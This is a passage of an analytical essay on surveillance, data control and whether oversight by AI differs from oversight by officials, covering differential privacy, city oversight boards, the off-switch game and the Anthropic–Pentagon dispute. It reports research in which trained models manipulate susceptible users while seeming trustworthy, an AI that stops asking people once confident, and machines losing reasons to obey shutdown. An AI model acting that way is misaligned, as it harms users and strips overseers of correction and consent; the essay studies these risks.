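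The city already knew where these residents lived, so staying uncounted would not have hidden them. It lacked evidence that they deserved somewhere else to live. A community's own record helps most when the overseer can already see the people or the land, and when a court, lender or city office will accept it. The community also needs to control the details. It can map its outer boundary and leave graves, sacred places and valuable trees off the copy it hands over. Federations that draw up the lists also gain power, because a family they leave out may lose its claim to a home.

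### Who controls the data

Indigenous organisations have tried to turn this control into a general rule. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). They were a response to an earlier set that encouraged scientists to make data easy to find and reuse. Under CARE, a tribe whose members gave blood for a diabetes study would have a say in whether another laboratory could use the samples to study migration, even if each donor had signed a consent form.

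Māori in New Zealand have gone further than most in seeking control over their data. Since 2015, a network called Te Mana Raraunga has argued that Māori should govern data about their people, language and land. The network is not asking for Māori to be left uncounted. Iwi (tribes) had relied on official census figures for planning, but in 2018 New Zealand moved most of its census online, and only about 68% of Māori responded. The statistics agency could not publish official iwi figures. The following year it signed an agreement with iwi leaders that was meant to give both sides equal standing in decisions about data.

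Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, shows how a community can control some of the data used to train AI. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences aloud, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and declined to give them to outside companies. But it could not protect everything that Māori speakers had put online, and OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, had learned some Māori from audio on the web.

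These principles bind only organisations that accept them or must follow them under a law or contract. They are strongest in practice when a community holds its own data, because a company that wants good recordings of a small language may have to negotiate with whoever holds them.

### Sharing an answer without the records

An overseer can sometimes learn what it needs about a population without learning much about anyone in it. Suppose a researcher uses an old survey method to find out how many of 1,000 villagers have attended banned meetings. Each villager secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails.

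A villager who attended says yes with probability 3/4, and one who didn't says yes with probability 1/4. If 100 of 1,000 villagers attended, about 75 of them and 225 of the others say yes, or 30% of the village. The researcher knows that the coins would make 25% say yes even if nobody had attended, so she doubles the 5-point difference and correctly estimates that 10% attended, while any villager who said yes can attribute that answer to the coin.

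Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes this precise. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set of results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The smaller ε is, the less a result can depend on one person. In the village, e^ε is 3 because someone who attended is three times as likely to say yes as someone who didn't. A single answer can therefore multiply the odds that a person attended by at most 3.

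Whether this protects a villager depends on how sure the police need to be before they act. Before the survey, each villager has a 10% chance of having attended. A yes triples the odds, which raises that chance to 25%. If the police act on any chance above 20%, they now have 300 people to arrest, though three-quarters of them did not attend. To keep everyone below 20%, a yes would have to multiply the odds by less than 2.25. That takes more random answers, and so a larger survey for the same accuracy. The protection also weakens with each further question about the same behaviour. Ten such questions could together multiply the odds by up to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

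Differential privacy protects communities much less than it protects individuals. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, adding random errors to counts of people in small areas. With a typical error of one or two people, nobody could be sure whether a particular person lived on a block, but a block with 40 Japanese American residents would still appear to have about 40. The army used counts like these to plan the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942.

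Structured transparency, set out by Andrew Trask and colleagues in 2020, aims to let information flow for one agreed purpose and no other. For example, a sniffer dog can tell an airport guard whether a suitcase holds explosives without anyone seeing the rest of the contents. Software could similarly let a benefits office ask a tax office whether a claimant earns less than a certain amount and receive only a yes or a no. Encryption can keep each side's records hidden while the calculation runs, and other techniques can let outsiders check that it ran as agreed.

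All this depends on who decides what to ask. The same dog could learn to smell the ink in banned books, and it would then find every traveller carrying one while leaving nearly everyone else alone. Narrow questions stop an overseer from searching through everything else, but the questions themselves can still be harmful. People would need some power over the list of permitted questions, and a guarantee that the overseer can't secretly keep a full copy of the data.

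### A seat on the oversight board

Several American cities have tried to give residents such power over police technology. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, compared Oakland and Detroit with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a risk score for child protection. They read 22 documents, including contracts, ordinances and minutes, to see what happened to residents' objections. They found what they call the legibility trap, in which agencies record public participation in categories chosen in advance, such as the number of meetings held or concerns about data security. An objection that fits these categories may improve the system, but there is no category for a demand not to use the system at all.

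Allegheny County reported six meetings about its tool for scoring families, including three early ones to collect feedback from outside "stakeholders". Those named in an official evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents listed the families to be scored as participants. In Detroit, the police bought facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public. A coalition opposed it for years, and the activist Tawana Petty told the city council in 2020 that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it, but the council extended the contract. A 2021 ordinance required a public hearing and a vote before the city acquired new surveillance technology, but let the police decide what counted as an emergency exception.

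Pandey and Saxena conclude that public participation can absorb opposition, because the city can truthfully say it consulted people. Their evidence fits this, but much of it also fits a simpler explanation, that opponents were heard and lost. One Detroit councillor argued that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and some residents presumably agreed with him. It is hard to tell from official documents whether he ignored opponents' objections or weighed them and disagreed. The study also covers three cases chosen for their differences, so it can't show how often participation fails.

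Oakland did better. After residents fought a planned surveillance centre at the port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. The council must now consider its recommendation and find that the benefits of a technology outweigh the costs before it approves a purchase. Pandey and Saxena attribute this partial success to four conditions:

- the law allowed a binding no before any particular dispute began;
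- the commission was independent of the police;
- the city had to justify each technology, so residents did not have to prove harm;
- the police had to report on its use every year.

They think all four came from political organising outside the city government. Unlike Detroit's campaigners, Oakland's had a law they could sue under, and they needed it. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and in 2021 a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to give it documents it had requested.

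## Would oversight by an AI differ from oversight by officials?

Oakland's commission reviews tools that police officers use, and an officer still decides whom to stop. An AI used as a tool ranks files or matches faces, and an official chooses what to do about the result. An AI overseer decides when to act, within whatever limits its owners set. Robodebt came close to this because its software raised debts that no official had looked at, but it applied one fixed rule. An AI overseer would assess each case and might respond in ways its designers had not thought of.

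In practice, oversight by officials can be hard to distinguish from oversight by an AI. An official who has to clear thousands of an AI's flags in a week may approve nearly all of them, adding little except delay. A useful test is how often someone looks at a single case and decides to do nothing. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and rated 445 of them "high-impact". These counts don't show how often officials overrule the systems.

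### A search that finds only one thing

Oversight by an AI could intrude less on privacy than oversight by officials. A guard who opens a suitcase sees the owner's medicines and letters, but a sniffer dog can check it without revealing them. *The Future of Surveillance*, a 2018 talk by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, explored how societies might get more benefit from surveillance without more harm. Garfinkel has since used the sniffer dog as an analogy for software that screens data without showing it to anyone.

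The FBI, for example, once collected about 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers near several rural banks to find a phone that had been close to more than one robbery. Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later proposed a way to compare such lists in encrypted form, so that investigators would see only the numbers the lists had in common.

A machine has no private reasons to pry, whereas *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* describes officials who might look up what their ex-girlfriends are doing. Many people already prefer a machine to a human listener. A teenager may type a question about contraception into a search engine because she doesn't want to ask anyone she knows, even though a company may store the question.

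Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, tested whether people mind digital surveillance less than surveillance by informers. In March 2019, he surveyed 539 students at two Chinese universities about an imaginary dispute. In the scenario, a university moves students to a worse dormitory without a refund, and the students consider complaining to the education ministry. Some respondents then read that the university was using informers, some that it was monitoring the students digitally, and some that it didn't know who was taking part. The table covers the 353 respondents who answered the same questions before and after.

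| Measure | Average | Effect of informers | Effect of digital monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in fellow students (0–10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0–10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | no clear change |
| Expected share of students who would join in | 43.7% | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |
| Own willingness to join in (1–4) | 2.3 | no clear change | −0.28 |

Digital monitoring damaged trust less than half as much as informers did, but it discouraged protest at least as well. Informers had less effect on students' own willingness to join, perhaps because the complaint was made online. Further analysis suggested that students held back mainly because they expected fewer others to join, not because they trusted each other less.

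The informer scenario also reminded students that informers betray people for personal gain, which may explain some of its effect. And a dormitory dispute is much less frightening than a political one. Xu found a similar pattern in a national survey that was under way in August 2015, when explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people and the government increased online surveillance and censorship. People interviewed afterwards were less confident about speaking freely or petitioning the government, but trusted each other as much as before.

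### What the dog leaves out

Unlike a sniffer dog, a computer system usually keeps a copy of what it examines, so someone may choose to look at the data later even if nobody needs to now. The IRS's address files show how a new government can find a new use for old records. Retraining a dog takes months, but an agency could change what an AI model looks for by rewriting a sentence of its instructions, then run it again on all the stored data.

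AI can also extend a narrow search to everyone. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that a dog's sniff of a suitcase is not a search under the Constitution, largely because it reveals only whether the suitcase contains drugs. A handler still has to bring the dog to each suitcase. If courts treated an AI scan the same way, police could run one on every message in the country without a warrant.

The two kinds of oversight may also differ in how much resistance they provoke. Xu concludes that digital surveillance can expand quickly because people resist it so little, which means its gentleness helps the regime. East Germans could suspect their neighbours and resent the state for it, but people who never notice a system have no reason to organise against it. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that in democracies, many small intrusions gradually condition a society to being watched.

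Even real dogs may have this effect. In 2018 the US airport security agency began to favour breeds such as spaniels and retrievers, which employees said wouldn't scare children. *Springer Spaniels, Civil Liberties, and the Fourth Amendment* raises the concern that Americans may have "traded our privacy for cute dogs".

*Knowing Is Disturbing*, based on a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, found that learning about digital control slightly increased people's negative emotions and greatly reduced their positive ones. So the calm that Xu observed may depend partly on ignorance. Even an otherwise harmless system would need to be disclosed to the people it watches so that they could decide whether to tolerate it.

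### Monitoring everyone to stop a few

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a danger that might justify surveillance even if people hated it. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs, for example, would have been a black ball if anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery.

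Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says, roughly, that some level of technology almost certainly brings devastation unless the world has left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This has three parts:

- states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns;
- no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems;
- people's motives vary so much that a few would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could.

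The Next Web (2019) lists his four possible remedies: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He doubts that the first two could go far enough. To illustrate the third, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and alerts a human officer if something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

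Suppose that 80 of the world's 8 billion people would use such a weapon, and the system flags 79 of them and one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million people, roughly 100,000 of them innocent for every real plotter. If a police visit costs $1,000 and stopping a plotter is worth $1 trillion, a visit is justified whenever the chance that someone is a plotter exceeds one in a billion. Almost any suspicion would meet that threshold, so the police should visit all 8 million. Without the system, each person on Earth would have a one in 100 million chance of being a plotter, which is also above the threshold, so in theory the system spares 99.9% of people a visit. But nobody could carry out a worldwide search, so compared with what police do now, the system adds 8 million visits.

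In a passage quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Bostrom calls protection from such risks "a considerable reason" for surveillance and global governance, one whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also discusses the dangers, including that a government could build the system for emergencies and then use it to rule. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system works and showing officials only what they need. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

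Critics question both the danger and the remedy. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. Others think a world government with these powers would itself be one of the worst risks, since there would be nobody outside it to help overthrow it. This second objection seems more serious, because several governments have already used surveillance against whole populations, whereas a black ball is hypothetical. But the objection would weaken if someone invented a cheap weapon that could kill millions, and a government that had no safeguards ready by then would probably begin surveillance without them.

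### A system that learns what people want

A sniffer dog and a panopticon both look for something that officials have chosen in advance. An AI could instead start by finding out what the people under its care want. The best-known formal version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed in 2016. It is a game between a person and a machine:

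1. Both get the same score, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are.
2. The machine starts with a range of possible preferences and a probability for each.
3. It watches what the person does and updates these probabilities.
4. It takes the action with the best expected score, given what it still doesn't know.

In one of their examples, a woman and a robot make office supplies. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips and would make two of them if she were working alone. But the robot would infer a much stronger preference from this and make 90 paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she instead makes one of each, as a signal,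 the robot makes 50 of each and the total value is 51.

By making herself easier to read, she gives up 0.04 on her own work but gains 3.2 on the robot's, because the robot can then serve her better. This is about the purest case for legibility as protection, since the overseer has no goals other than hers.

*The Off-Switch Game*, a follow-up paper by the same group, showed that uncertainty also gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose an AI that runs a village's water supply is considering closing the old well. It estimates that the villagers are equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6, so the expected gain from going ahead is 2. If it asks first, they will agree only if they stand to gain, so the expected gain is 5. After reading years of their messages, it estimates a 95% chance that they would gain. The expected gain is now 9.2 if it goes ahead and 9.5 if it asks. If the delay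 from asking reduces the gain by 1, the AI will now go ahead without asking.

The villagers therefore lose their say because they are easy to read. An overseer that knows them well enough has no reason of its own to consult them, although one village in twenty in this position would be worse off. The overseer's deference also depends on its model of people being roughly right. In 2018 Ryan Carey described cases in which a programmer's mistake in that model removes the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. The original game also includes only one person, so it offers no way to choose between the conflicting preferences of a village's many people.

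### From learning preferences to changing them

The game assumes that the machine's score is what the person really values. Companies can't measure what people really value, so they often use something they can measure, such as thumbs-up clicks. A system can then raise its score by changing the user instead of helping them. Russell has warned that an algorithm that selects what people see online can get more clicks by making their tastes more predictable. Governments similarly got farmers to use standard measures, though the farmers at least knew it was happening.

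Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. One model, acting as a therapist, learned to encourage a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. Adding safety training or a second model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings, but in others it produced subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem.

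All of these users were language models whose descriptions included their weaknesses, so the study shows what training can produce but not how often it happens. Some evidence comes from real users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026) of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, found that fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably than others.

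Knowing more about someone doesn't always make them much easier to persuade. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, the odds that the opponent moved towards its view were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no reliable advantage. But Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, found that personalisation mattered far less than training a model to persuade, and that the more persuasive models made more false claims.

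The larger study is better evidence about political arguments, but it doesn't cover Williams and colleagues' finding that a system can use what it knows to choose whom to manipulate. An overseer that manipulated one person in fifty would look trustworthy to the other forty-nine and to most inspectors.

### Measuring what crosses a community's boundary

Protecting a community's preferences does little good if an overseer can change them. In a 2022 series of essays called *«Boundaries»*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed instead to protect the line between a community and everything outside it. He divides the world into an inside, an outside and a membrane between them. A cell has a literal membrane, while a village's might consist of a council that speaks for it, a market where it trades and a gate where visitors ask to come in.

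The definition uses mutual information, the same measure in bits that Touchette and Lloyd applied to control. In simplified form,

leak = I(inside now; outside next | membrane now, outside now)

intrusion = I(outside now; inside next | membrane now, inside now)

The leak is what outsiders learn about the inside without it passing through the membrane. Suppose a village is equally likely to have voted for or against a dam. If its council announces the result, the leak is zero, because the news came through the membrane. If an overseer learns the result from a hidden microphone, the leak is one bit. The overseer learns the same thing in both cases, but only in the first did the village choose to share it. Intrusion is influence from outside that reaches the inside without passing through the membrane. Secretly altering the messages villagers send one another is intrusion under this definition,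 but putting an advert on the market notice board isn't.

This measure captures something that counting interventions misses, and it doesn't require an AI to know what the villagers want. But the leak can be low even when outsiders know a lot. If an overseer can already predict everything that happens in the village from data about similar places, nothing is left to leak, and the measure is zero. Someone also has to decide where the membrane is. The council may speak for the village while silencing some of its people, as those excluded by Kahnawà:ke's marriage rules might point out. So far the proposal is a definition, and nobody has built an overseer that obeys it.

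### Who can refuse?

Officials sometimes refuse orders. IRS lawyers twice turned down requests for millions of taxpayers' records, and on 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, an East German border officer, opened his crossing in Berlin to the crowd without permission. Rulers need many officials, any of whom might refuse. If an operation needs 100 officials and each has an independent 3% chance of refusing, the chance that all 100 comply is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Copies of one AI model doing the same work would probably all comply or all refuse. In that case, a 3% chance of refusal leaves a 97% chance that the operation goes ahead.

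One official's refusal seldom stops an order by itself, though it may cause a delay or a leak to a newspaper. Officials can also refuse to do what is fair. For decades, registrars in the American South turned away Black citizens who were entitled to vote, and an obedient machine would have registered them. Replacing officials with such a machine would remove a check on both good and bad orders.

This check is already getting weaker in the United States, because officials who can be fired for refusing have more reason to comply. Caputo describes a February 2026 rule that lets the government move career officials into posts where it can fire them at will, and a June Supreme Court ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, that ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president.

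Developers could train AI systems to refuse some orders. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude says Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally needed, and should refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. Such refusals would restore something like the obstacle that officials could pose by refusing to cooperate. But the company would choose which orders count as illegitimate, and the people under surveillance would have no more say than before.

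### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse through its contract. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, under terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, says that Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept and that it refused the day before. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

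Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful. According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the judge found that it was retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government's position and that there was no credible threat behind it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

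The majority's reasoning in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) centers on refusals by Claude and Anthropic. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that Anthropic and the department had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. They reasoned that the department therefore couldn't be sure Claude would "perform as needed and intended". The court rejected the free speech claim because it thought the department had responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its views about regulation.

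The government has a reasonable argument that Congress should decide what surveillance to forbid. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and soldiers may die if software stops working during an operation. But the law permits a great deal of surveillance, including buying Americans' location data without a warrant. A department that only wanted reliable software could also have bought it elsewhere without calling the company a security risk, a label that affects what other military contractors can use.

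On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands until the court agrees to do so. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026). On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that he expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

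Meanwhile the department found other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the department was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks. So one company's refusal may have delayed the government and cost it money without preventing any surveillance. It did make the disagreement public, which officials who refuse in private seldom do. A refusal by all the leading suppliers would have been much harder to work around, but it would also have given a handful of companies a veto over an elected government.

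### Making the overseer readable

If courts and the public can't rely on officials or suppliers to refuse, they need to be able to see what an overseer is doing. Caputo uses "scrutability" to mean how well people can understand their government, and describes it as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. It requires that people be able to find out both why an agency made a decision and who was responsible for it.

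Caputo argues that agencies have had to become more complex to deal with railways, pollution and other technical problems, and that courts then struggled to follow them. Courts and Congress responded by demanding more procedure, which made government harder to follow in a different way. A recent change to one number in an American air quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. AI could help by letting a judge or a campaign group question such a record with little effort. MacIver's measure, the work an observer must do to understand someone, would then fall for citizens observing the state as well as for the state observing them.

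He proposes three rules for agencies that use AI:

- a dossier for each system, recording its purpose, its test results, how the agency monitors it and which version made each decision;
- a trigger that treats a large enough change to the model as a change to the rule it applies, so that the agency has to go through the usual public process;
- "deference to audit", which means that courts trust an agency's system if the agency has properly tested it for quality, fairness and accuracy.

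The second rule addresses a gap. An agency that rewrote its definition of fraud would normally have to tell people, but one that installed a new model could change who counts as suspicious without changing its regulations. The third rule is riskier because a system that reliably identified everyone who prayed at home would pass a test of accuracy. Auditors would also have to examine what the system looks for, and agencies would resist that most strongly for police and intelligence systems, where secrecy is easiest to defend.

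Judges and auditors are also not the people under surveillance. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy, because people judge authority by whether they recognise who made the rules, understand the reasons and can challenge the result. He doesn't think every output needs a technical explanation. An agency could publish stable principles for what its system will and won't do, send a short, plain letter when a decision has serious consequences, and offer an impartial review that can correct the rule as well as the individual case.

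A letter of this kind is easy to produce, and an AI can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its decision. The second look matters more, because a reviewer can change one fact in the file and see whether the result changes. In the case of the villagers with the well, it would also mean asking again the question that the AI stopped asking once it was 95% sure of the answer.
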